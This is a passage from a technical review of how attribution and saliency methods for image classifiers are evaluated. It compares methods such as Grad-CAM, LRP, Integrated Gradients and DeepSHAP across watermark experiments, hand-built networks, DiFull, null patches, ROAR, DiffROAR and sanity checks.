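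A low score for a black pixel correctly describes its contribution relative to a black baseline, but it misleads a user who reads the map as a list of what the network relies on. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes an alternative, expected gradients, which averages over many baselines taken from the dataset, so no single colour is unimportant by definition. Clark and colleagues did not test this method.

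The other two methods, Deconvnet and LRP-αβ, behaved differently. Like the edge filter, Deconvnet still gave the watermark extra attribution in every setting after the reversal. This fits *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), which concluded that Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation partly reconstruct the image and reveal little about the network's decision. LRP-αβ also kept its upward shift, but the paper is inconsistent about which settings showed it. Its results section reports the shift in all three, while its discussion mentions only clue and novelty. The difference matters because a method that marked the watermark when it was a clue but not when it was noise would be doing what its users hope for.

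"Salience" therefore covers at least two mechanisms. Three of the methods followed brightness relative to the baseline, and Deconvnet followed edges. Those three methods are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

### Brightening and darkening whole photographs

A second experiment changed the brightness of whole photographs. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and encoded each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. They adjusted the lightness so that it averaged 0.5 in normal images, about 0.33 in darkened ones and about 0.67 in brightened ones.

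In the clue setting, half of the animals were darkened and half of the vehicles were brightened. In the noise setting, a quarter of each class was darkened and another quarter was brightened. In the third setting, all the training images had normal lightness. The networks trained in the clue setting again learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.97 on images with the same lightness pattern and 0.64 on images in which lightness was uninformative.

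Darkness and brightness were equally informative, because every darkened training image showed an animal and every brightened one showed a vehicle. If a map reflected how informative a feature was, it should have given the lightness channel more attribution in both cases. Four of the five methods instead gave it more in brightened images and less in darkened ones, whatever the training setting.

Deconvnet was the exception. In the clue setting, it gave lightness slightly more attribution in both darkened and brightened images, and in the other two settings there was no noticeable difference. This is the pattern we would expect if attribution reflected informativeness. The success is surprising because Deconvnet supposedly just reconstructs the image, and it suggests that the earlier analysis doesn't cover everything the method does.

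Deconvnet is also the only one of the five that does not multiply by the pixel's value. LRP-αβ multiplies by it in the first layer, where the terms zᵢⱼ are pixel values times weights. The lightness results may therefore reflect this multiplication more than they reflect attribution methods in general.

### Whether the uninformative watermark affected the output

Any attribution to the watermark in the noise and novelty settings is an error under the statistical association property. If importance instead means influence on the network, such attribution could be correct, because a watermark that is statistically unrelated to the class can still change the class scores.

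In the novelty setting, the watermark almost certainly affected the networks' output. Their AUROC fell from 89.8 without watermarks to 87.1 when half of each class had one, and to 84.7 when most of the marked images were dogs. If the watermark had only made cats and dogs harder to tell apart, the last two figures should have been similar. The extra drop suggests that in at least some networks the watermark pushed the output towards "cat". The high ratios in this setting, up to 3.18, may partly reflect this real effect.

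In the noise setting, there is little sign that the watermark consistently pushed the network towards one class. If it had, the AUROC would have risen or fallen on the test images where most marked animals are dogs, but it was 88.7 there, compared with 88.6 when the watermark was balanced. The pixels could still have influenced the network in another way. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may subtract the watermark to recover the picture underneath, in which case it needs the watermark's pixels to keep its output steady.

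They reject suppression as the main explanation because attribution was not higher in the noise setting than in the novelty setting. But suppression could have raised attribution in the noise setting while novelty raised it in the novelty setting. A single cause in all three settings is the simpler explanation, but the experiment does not rule out a mixture.

Clark and colleagues had both versions of every test image, so they could have measured how much the watermark changed each network's class score. They report only the AUROC. A large ratio in images where the score did not change would have been much stronger evidence that the maps were wrong.

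Even that comparison would have needed signed attributions. Large positive and negative scores can cancel and leave the output unchanged, as with the dog patch in BAM, but Clark and colleagues use a ratio of absolute scores, which hides the cancellation.

### Gaps in the evidence for salience

The paper's title refers to explanations of machine learning models in general, but the study leaves out the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LIME. These methods can behave quite differently. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that SmoothGrad reliably located known anatomical features and lesions in brain scans where LRP and Grad-CAM failed. In BAM, images for two networks contained the same pasted dog, and Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog depended strongly on the network.

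Clark and colleagues also tested only one kind of network, a small CNN, and one watermark design. They did not vary how conspicuous the watermark was while keeping its role the same, which they suggest as future work. Existing evidence does not strongly support the idea that conspicuous features attract more attribution. When Zhou and colleagues made their alterations more visible, attribution to them did not reliably increase, and in BackX more visible triggers were no easier to find. But the networks in both studies relied on the planted features, and a conspicuous but useless feature might still attract attribution.

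### Comparing networks on the same images

Attribution maps can still reveal differences between networks if the images stay the same. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra images. They varied the share of marked zebras between training sets. They then computed LRP maps for test images that all had the watermark, and ranked the watermark against parts of the animal such as the eyes and mane.

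The watermark ranked higher in networks trained on more marked zebras. It stood out clearly once 15% of the training zebras were marked, when the networks' accuracy still showed little sign of the shortcut. Salience can't explain the trend, since the watermark was equally conspicuous in the test images for every network.

The result may differ because Hinns and Martens averaged the signed scores within each region before taking the absolute value, which lets positive and negative scores on a useless watermark cancel. Their ranking was still a poor measure of how much the networks relied on the watermark. As the share of zebras with a watermark rose above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap between marked and unmarked test images grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points.

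Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) explicitly compare networks in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. In one experiment, they suspected that a hair-colour classifier was using gender, because nearly all the blond people in its training data were women and nearly all the others were men. They trained two more networks, one to classify hair colour, using more balanced data, and one to classify gender. For each network, they ranked the regions of the image by their average Grad-CAM attribution. They measured how closely the original classifier's ranking followed the gender network's, after removing whatever the balanced network's ranking could predict.

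The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50 when only 0.5% of the training images broke the link between hair colour and gender. As Achara and colleagues added more such images, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays and the patient's sex, it fell towards zero. A region that attracts attribution in every network because it is conspicuous has little effect on this measure, since it also receives attribution in the balanced network.

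The correlation doesn't prove that the suspect network uses gender, and the balanced network may have shortcuts of its own. The method also requires images labeled for the suspected attribute. Nobody could have used it to discover the horse watermark, because nobody knew there was a watermark to label.

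## Networks built so that some pixels cannot affect the output

The designers of a dataset decide how the labels follow from the images, but not what a network learns. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a dataset of two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge. The other had a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. Either the central shapes or the edge shapes are enough to tell the images apart, so a designer would put both in the ground-truth mask. The trained network classified both images correctly. It still did so when shown only the edge shapes, but it did no better than guessing when shown only the central ones.

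Two images are a crude test, and the central shapes may still have changed the class scores. But one example is enough to show that perfect accuracy doesn't validate a mask. A map that correctly left the central shapes blank would score lower against the mask.

Some earlier designs address this objection better than others. SMERF's comparisons of images that differ in one object, Zhou and colleagues' reassigned labels, and the trojan triggers all give good evidence of what the network relies on. XAI-TRIS had no such check, and CLEVR-XAI had only an indirect one. Zhang and colleagues say that Zhou and colleagues, among others, cannot guarantee what the network uses, but this criticism is too harsh for the altered region.

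The objection is fair for individual pixels, though. A network that recognised SMERF's large box by its corners would pass the check, and a correct attribution map would mark the four corners instead of the whole box. To know whether each pixel affects the output, researchers have to build the network as well as the data.

### A network that counts coloured pixels

Zhang and colleagues set all the weights of their networks by hand. In their main task, each image is 224 × 224 pixels and has four patches, each with its own colour, on a dark grey background with colour values (20, 20, 20). A random half of the pixels in each patch have the patch's colour, and the rest are grey. The class is the colour with the most pixels.

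The network first checks every pixel for every class colour. It does this with a pair of functions made of ReLUs:

G(x, i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

E(x, N) = ReLU(G(x, N − 1) − G(x, N))

For whole numbers, G is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so E is 1 only if x equals N. A detector for the orange with the values (255, 127, 0) then computes

ReLU(E(red, 255) + E(green, 127) + E(blue, 0) − 2)

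An orange pixel gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If any of the three values is different, the result is 0.

Convolutional layers then sum the detectors' outputs across the image to count the pixels of each colour. The last layers pass these counts on unchanged, and a final step turns them into probabilities. Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, every pixel of the other three colours lowers it, and grey pixels have no effect on it. The ground-truth values for these three groups of pixels are therefore 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

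In a second task, the network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. This network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable to a small trained network.

Trained networks often react unpredictably to inputs unlike their training images. To imitate this in the colour task, Zhang and colleagues add channels that switch on wherever a pixel is neither grey nor one of the class colours, and connect these channels to the counting layers at random. Pure black switches these channels on, even though it looks almost the same as the background.

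### Where each method went wrong

Zhang and colleagues score maps by precision and recall. Precision is the share of attribution inside the mask. Recall measures how fully the map covers the mask after they scale the attribution scores to between −1 and 1. They combine the two into an F1 score (the harmonic mean) and count anything below 0.5 as a failure. A method that fails on one network does not work on every network of this type, but a method that passes may still fail on others.

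- **Integrated Gradients and occlusion** failed with a black baseline and passed with the grey of the background.
- **LIME** depended on how it divided the image into groups of pixels. It failed with one segmentation algorithm (Felzenszwalb), reached 0.5 but not 0.6 with another (Quickshift), and exceeded 0.6 with a third (Segment Anything). All pixels in a group get the same score, so a group that mixes coloured and grey pixels can't be right.
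- **DeepSHAP** found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the sign was ignored and failed on positive and negative contributions separately.
- **Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation** passed, but on easier terms. IBA adds noise to a hidden layer and keeps the regions whose information the prediction needs, while Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. None of the three can show negative contributions, so Zhang and colleagues scored them on positive ones only, against a blurred mask. Grad-CAM lost precision because enlarging its coarse map blurs it.

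DeepSHAP's sign errors may come from the black baseline rather than the method itself. The experiments used a black baseline for DeepSHAP and tried the grey one only for Integrated Gradients and occlusion. In the black-and-white task, where the background is black, DeepSHAP, LRP and Integrated Gradients were all close to perfect, although that task has no negative contributions to get wrong. Guided Backpropagation also marked black pixels inside the patches.

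Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answer, they could also test the common practice of judging maps by changing pixels and measuring the effect on the output. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in order of their attribution, and Deletion removes them in that order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with their total attribution. In the colour task, the rankings of eight methods by Insertion, Deletion and Sensitivity-N had correlations of 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65, respectively, with the ranking by F1.

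Zhang and colleagues blame the black replacement pixels, which activate the extra channels. They report higher correlations (0.42, 0.61 and 0.81) for a network without this effect. According to their appendix, however, this network kept the extra channels, and they computed the F1 scores from a different mask, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The black-and-white task supports their explanation better. Its replacement pixels have the true background colour, and the correlations were between 0.94 and 1.00, though the measures were adapted to the task.

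### DiFull and DiPart

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) keep the weights of trained networks and cut some of the connections. The work extends a 2022 conference paper and starts from the grid pointing game, an existing test in which a network receives four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid. The map for one class should put its positive attribution in that class's cell, where a uniform map would put a quarter of it.

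This test is imperfect because all four photographs can affect every class score. If two cells show dogs of different breeds, the second dog may raise the score for the first breed, so a map that marks both dogs could be correct.

In DiFull, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own classifier. The score for the top left cell has no connection to the other three cells, so changing their pixels cannot affect it. Any attribution to those pixels is an error, whether importance means contribution or influence and whatever the baseline. Rao and colleagues also put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell to catch methods that mark everything that looks like the class.

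DiPart separates the cells less completely. The whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, and only the classifiers are separate, so features near the edge of a cell are still slightly affected by the neighbouring cells.

Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps for each method in each test, using ImageNet photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. They also applied every method at several depths by treating the activations of a middle or final convolutional layer as the input. Grad-CAM normally works at the final convolutional layer, so it explains only the last part of the network, which is much easier than explaining the whole network from the pixels. The table shows the results for VGG19 and ResNet152. Five other networks gave similar results.

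| Method | DiFull | Grid pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Near-perfect at every depth | Poor at the input, noisy at the final layer |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Near-perfect at every depth | Poor at the input, about as good as Grad-CAM at the final layer |
| LRP, positive terms only in most convolutional layers | Near-perfect at every depth | Good at every depth |
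| Grad-CAM | Poor at the input, divided between the two cells of the same class at the final layer | Poor at the input, good at the final layer |
| Occlusion | Near-perfect at the input, slightly worse deeper in the network | Better at deeper layers |
| RISE | Poor at every depth | Poor at every depth |

DiPart gave almost the same results as DiFull, except that gradient-based methods spilled slightly over the edges of the cell.

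The gradient automatically gets a near-perfect score because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. This score doesn't measure whether the gradient marks the right pixels inside the connected cell. In the ten-input example, the gradient marked empty positions that were connected to the output, and DiFull can't detect that kind of error. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good score on DiFull necessary but not sufficient.

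### Why Grad-CAM marks the wrong dog

Grad-CAM fails because it averages derivatives over the whole grid. Suppose a feature map responds to dogs and has the value 5 at both dogs. The derivative of the class score is 0.4 throughout the top left cell and 0 in the other three cells. The average is 0.1, so Grad-CAM multiplies the entire feature map by 0.1 and gives both dogs an attribution of 0.5. Layer-CAM, a related method that does not average, gave no attribution to the second dog.

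This failure matters less for some ordinary networks. In a ResNet, the final convolutional layer feeds directly into an average over all positions, so the derivative is the same at every position and Grad-CAM can average it without losing information. Cutting the connections makes the derivative vary by position. A trained network can also learn to treat positions differently, as the BlockMNIST-Top networks did when they ignored most of the bottom block. Rao and colleagues see a practical risk in such cases, where a network uses only a fixed part of the image.

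RISE has a different problem because it gives a disconnected pixel a score equal to the network's average confidence over all the random masks, which is greater than zero. More masks would reduce the noise but not this constant background. Rao and colleagues got similar results in a smaller trial with 6,000 masks instead of 1,000.

LRP passed, but Rao and colleagues found a way to make it fail without changing any of the network's outputs. They added a layer with two extra units. One sums the activations from the disconnected cells, the other computes the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer. For example, a unit might receive 2 from the connected cell, 100 from the first extra unit and −100 from the second, which still totals 2. An LRP rule that keeps only positive terms divides the relevance in proportion to the 2 and the 100, so 98% goes to the disconnected cells.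 In the experiment, nearly all the attribution moved to those cells.

The map is wrong even though the disconnected pixels now activate some hidden units, because it is supposed to explain the output and those pixels have no effect on it. The construction shows that the near-perfect score depends on how the network is written down as well as on what it computes. It doesn't show how often LRP goes wrong in practice, since nobody trains a network with such a layer.

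LRP's results also depend on how much extra weight its rule gives to positive terms. In the grid pointing game, LRP did poorly with little or no extra weight, especially at the input. Rao and colleagues think that favouring positive terms helps because it preserves the signs found at the final layer, where most methods work well. However, the map then leaves out negative contributions inside the network.

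Blurring can make up for some of the difference between depths. When Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps at the input of VGG19, the maps located the right cell better than Grad-CAM did at the final layer. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG19, but not on ResNet152. On DiFull, it lowered the scores slightly because it spread attribution into disconnected cells.

### Patches optimised to have no effect

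Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, leave a trained ImageNet network intact and optimise the image instead. They place two patches on a background of random noise. The first patch, f, raises the score of a class a. The second, n, raises the score of another class but should be a null feature for a. To achieve this, the optimisation keeps the following sum small, where Φ is the score of class a:

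(Φ(f and n) − Φ(f))² + (Φ(n) − Φ(noise alone))²

The first term makes n irrelevant when f is present, and the second makes it irrelevant when f is absent, so an attribution map for class a should leave n blank.

Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 such images. In a separate test, they used a single patch that mattered to one class but not to another, and measured how similar the two classes' attribution maps were on that patch. Lower scores are better in both columns.

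| Method | Attribution to the null patch | Similarity of the maps for two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 |
| Input gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 |

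The paper defines the first column as the null patch's share of the total attribution, but DeepSHAP's value is above 1, which is impossible for a share of unsigned scores. It is safer to use the figures to rank the methods than to read them as percentages.

Extremal Perturbation did not mark the null patch when there was a better one to mark, but it marked a lone patch even for the class that patch didn't affect. Results again depended on the depth of the layer used. Grad-CAM++ gave the null patch 0.453 at the last group of layers in a ResNet and 0.827 at the first, while IBA gave it 0.211 at the last and 0.315 at the first.

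In a third test, either of two patches alone raised the class score as much as both together, and a good map should have marked both. Extremal Perturbation usually marked only one, as expected of a method that looks for the smallest sufficient region. Guided Backpropagation did best, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against giving it credit because it also marks null patches.

These rankings are almost the reverse of those from DiFull, where the gradient was near-perfect and Grad-CAM failed. In DiFull, no null pixel can affect the score, whereas an optimised patch only has to leave the score unchanged as a whole, so the effects of its pixels can cancel, as in BAM's dog patch. The score may be sensitive to those individual pixels, as the gradient indicates. A coarse method like Grad-CAM has an advantage on optimised patches because it doesn't resolve single pixels.

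The patch's lack of effect is also approximate, because the optimisation has to balance it against other goals. Ashkan Khakzar later co-wrote *AttributionLab*, which criticises the approach, arguing that generated patches are unlike the training images and that nobody knows which parts of them contribute.

### A unit test in numbers

Software engineers use unit tests to check one function of a program at a time. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods, using small networks that each isolate one behaviour. Most of the tests use a few numbers as input instead of an image.

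In the test for conflicting features, an input x adds to the output unless a switch c cancels it. With a weight of 2, the output is 2x if c = 0, and 0 if c = 1. Suppose that x = 3 and c = 1, so the output is 0. Lee and colleagues obtain the correct scores by setting the inputs to zero one after the other:

1. Setting c to 0 raises the output from 0 to 6, so the score of c is 0 − 6 = −6.
2. Setting x to 0 then lowers the output from 6 to 0, so the score of x is 6 − 0 = 6.

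The software's documentation page, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting*, likewise describes the switch's score as the cancelled contribution with its sign reversed.

For positive x, a simplified version of such a network is ReLU(2x − 1000c). At x = 3 and c = 1, the ReLU receives −994, so both derivatives are 0 and gradient times input assigns 0 to both inputs. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also assigns 0 to both, because the ReLU receives a negative number at every point on the path after the baseline. In the experiments, these two methods and DeepLIFT each had a mean squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

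The exact Shapley values in the example are 3 for x and −3 for c, so they don't match the official answer either. They average over both orders of setting the inputs to 0, while Lee and colleagues use only one. In the other order, x is set to 0 first, and the output stays at 0 through both steps. Both correct scores would then be 0, which is what the gradient-based methods gave.

Lee and colleagues use that order in another test, where the switch changes the weight of x instead of cancelling it. There the gradient-based methods had an error of 0 and the sampled Shapley values an error of 0.073. Which methods did best in each test depended largely on the order the testers chose.

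The tests are more reliable when the correct answer doesn't depend on such a choice. In one of them, some inputs add the same amount to every class score and so cannot change the class probabilities. DeepLIFT gave these inputs large attributions, with an average squared value of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a mistake in Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong point. With the step in the right place, the error was 0. Such a bug would be hard to find with a trained network, because the unexpected attributions could reflect something unusual that the network had learned.

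XAI-Units also includes images of shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, but it provides only trained networks for them. On the balanced version, where the background does not help predict the label, about 95% of the attribution for a convolutional network fell on the object, compared with about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background more, or the attribution methods may have been less accurate for it. Without a check of what the networks used, we cannot tell which explanation is right, and this is the problem that led Lee and colleagues to build networks by hand.

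### Baselines that decide the result

The baseline can determine a test's result, just as the order can. Lee and colleagues test inputs where the value 0 is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0, and argue that a good method should give such an input a non-zero score. But their formula for the correct score compares each input with a baseline of 0. An input of 0 therefore has a correct score of 0, and the test marks a method that ignores it as right.

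In AttributionLab, Integrated Gradients went from failing to passing when the baseline changed from black (0, 0, 0) to grey (20, 20, 20), a difference most people would barely notice. This happens because changing a pixel from black to grey switches off some of the extra channels, which affects the output. Integrated Gradients is therefore right to give a grey pixel a score relative to black, but that score counts as an error because the mask is defined relative to grey. Without the extra channels, black and grey images would both have a count of zero for every class colour, and grey pixels would score 0 with either baseline.

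The result is still a useful warning, because black is the usual baseline and many networks were never trained on an entirely black image. Zhang and colleagues knew the right baseline only because they had built the network to ignore it. They recommend more research on finding good baselines, but their experiment doesn't show how to find one for a trained network.

### Differences between hand-built and trained networks

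Both Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues concede that methods may behave differently on trained networks. AttributionLab's colour detectors show how unusual a hand-built network can be. On the straight path from grey to orange, the orange detector stays at 0 until the last 0.3%, and nearly every colour before that sets off the extra channels. Approximating the integral with 50 evenly spaced steps could miss the detector's response altogether. Trained networks also have flat stretches and sudden changes, but there is no reason to expect them to respond to a single exact shade.

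Lee and colleagues compared the hand-built networks with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. On conflicting features, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for the trained ones. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so that fewer derivatives are zero. When the switch changed the weight of x, the error was 0 for the hand-built network and 0.084 for the trained ones. Hand-built networks can therefore make a method look worse or better than it would on a trained network. But the trained networks only approximated the rules, so some of their attribution error may come from what they learned.

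If a method fails on a hand-built network, it doesn't work on every network of that type. Someone with one particular trained network only needs the method to work on that network, and DiFull is more relevant to them because its weights come from ordinary training. DiFull and DiPart agree, which suggests that the results don't depend on cutting every connection, though both tests replace the usual single classifier with four separate ones.

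*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027) extended the approach to hand-designed vision transformers, which AttributionLab had left for later. Attribution methods marked every instance of a concept even when only some contributed to the output. Grad-CAM likewise marked the second dog in DiFull. Because BEAM used hand-designed networks and DiFull used trained weights, the error is unlikely to result from building networks by hand.

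## Tests on ordinary photographs, where the important pixels are unknown

Most people who use attribution maps have a trained network and unaltered photographs, but no way to get a ground-truth mask. Researchers evaluate maps without a mask by removing the marked pixels and watching the network's output, training a new network without those pixels, scrambling the network's weights, or comparing the maps with hand-drawn outlines.

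### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests, which Zhang and colleagues checked in AttributionLab, remove or add pixels in order of attribution, highest first. Researchers record the class score after each step and measure the area under the resulting curve. A good attribution map should give a small area for deletion, because the score drops early, and a large one for insertion.

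To remove a pixel, the experimenter has to give it another value. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, describe drawbacks of the three usual choices. The dataset's average colour barely changes a pixel that already has a similar colour, random noise adds sharp edges, and blurring leaves some of the information in place.

The main objection is that the altered photographs are unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information, so the original network failed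 largely because the images differed from its training data. Gevaert and colleagues delete at most 15% of the pixels to limit this effect.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree for a legitimate reason. Under the rule "1 if at least one box is present", an image with both boxes regains its label as soon as insertion restores one box, but deletion changes the label only after removing both. A map that marks a single box would score well on insertion and badly on deletion.

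### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the result. A better map should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They repeated this with 10% to 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on datasets of food and birds, training five networks each time.

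The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Two of its variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

To show that retraining is necessary, Hooker and colleagues generated examples of 16 numbers:

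x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label is whether *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of *a* are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal. Features were then removed in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve that lack the signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve were gone.

Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as a mistake of the test without retraining. But the twelve features are suppressors, because they contain the noise η that also affects the four informative ones. A linear model fitted to all sixteen features uses the twelve to cancel the noise, so it does fail when they are removed. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining features. Which test is right therefore depends on whether importance means influence on the original model, which deletion measures, or association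 with the label, which ROAR measures.

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one the maps describe. They argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the original network did not use them. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, a correct map marks the watermark, but a new network trained without it can learn to recognise the horse, and its accuracy may hardly fall. Gevaert and colleagues leave ROAR out of their comparison because it measures where the data contain information, not what a particular network uses.

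*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can use the positions of the removed pixels as cues to the class. For example, if a map marked a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole that the network could learn to associate with birds.

ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when pixels were removed in the order given by Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation did best, slightly ahead of the paper's own method, InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. Smooth maps lead to whole regions being removed, while scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels from which a network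 can guess the missing values.

### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to test whether large gradients mark more informative pixels than small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares two networks:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k%

Each image for the first network keeps only the k% of its pixels with the largest derivatives, and each image for the second keeps only the k% with the smallest. The other pixels are set to zero. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the highest-ranked ones.

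They computed DiffROAR on four datasets for values of k from 5% to 100%, averaging over five runs. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Gradients after standard training | Gradients after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | Positive | Positive, and considerably higher |
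| Fashion-MNIST | MLP | No better than random for most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

Allowing the attacker larger changes during adversarial training raised DiffROAR on all four datasets. Without retraining, the results were similar but less consistent across networks.

Shah and colleagues suggest that feature leakage explains the poor results of standard networks. Leakage can weaken a ranking, but it would not make DiffROAR negative in their ten-input example. The gradient there ranks the five positions where the signal can appear above the five where it never does, so the signal is always in the top half. A model retrained on the top half would reach 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for one retrained on the bottom half.

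Something else must have contributed to the negative values, possibly the arrangement of the pixels. If the top-ranked pixels sit close together, they repeat much of the same information, while low-ranked pixels scattered over the photograph may reveal more of it. This is at most part of the explanation, since adversarially trained networks tend to have more concentrated maps and still had positive values.

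Shah and colleagues acknowledge that neither ROAR nor DiffROAR is conclusive when the features a network learned are unknown, so they built BlockMNIST to check the result.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

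The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights of several layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by pixel values, which preserves the structure of the image. Anyone who looks only at absolute values could therefore mistake a map from a randomized network for a real explanation.

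Gevaert and colleagues repeated the weight test on eight datasets, counting a correlation above 0.2 as a failure. They confirmed the results for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. XRAI, which scores whole regions, passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but failed on other datasets.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because random numbers would pass perfectly. Gevaert and colleagues cite work showing that the test favours noisy maps for this reason. An accurate method may also fail if only some layers are randomised. Units with high activations may still contribute strongly to the output, so a map similar to the original may be correct. Gevaert and colleagues therefore randomise the whole network.

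The result of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained networks to classify different ones. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient, because its maps marked the object that determined the label and differed from those of a random network. When a photograph has one conspicuous object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object.

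### Overlap with outlines

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. A stricter measure is the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) computed both on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in *Does Explainability Transfer?* and found that the choice of measure changes the conclusion.

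The boxes are large and usually central, so a random pixel falls inside one about 61% of the time. Grad-CAM had a perfect score in the pointing game on three of the eight networks, but on those networks only 51 to 60% of its attribution was inside the object's exact outline, which encloses 18% of the average photograph. None of the six methods tested this way exceeded 60% on any network.

Attribution outside the object's outline may be correct, because networks can use the background, and attribution inside it may be wrong. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) also measured how similar a method's maps are for two different classes on the same image, where 1 means identical. On a ResNet-50, Guided Backpropagation won the pointing game for 84% of images, but its similarity was 0.98. Deconvnet won for 78%, with a similarity of 0.9999. Both methods find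 objects well, but their maps give almost no information about why the network chose one class over another.

### Whether the measures agree

*On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) applied several measures to the same maps. The table shows six of the paper's eight methods on a ResNet-50. ROAD is a version of deletion that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, so that the shape of the removed area reveals less.

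| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ROAD (lower is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 91.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 86.3% |
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 0.199 | 80.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 0.238 | 83.7% |
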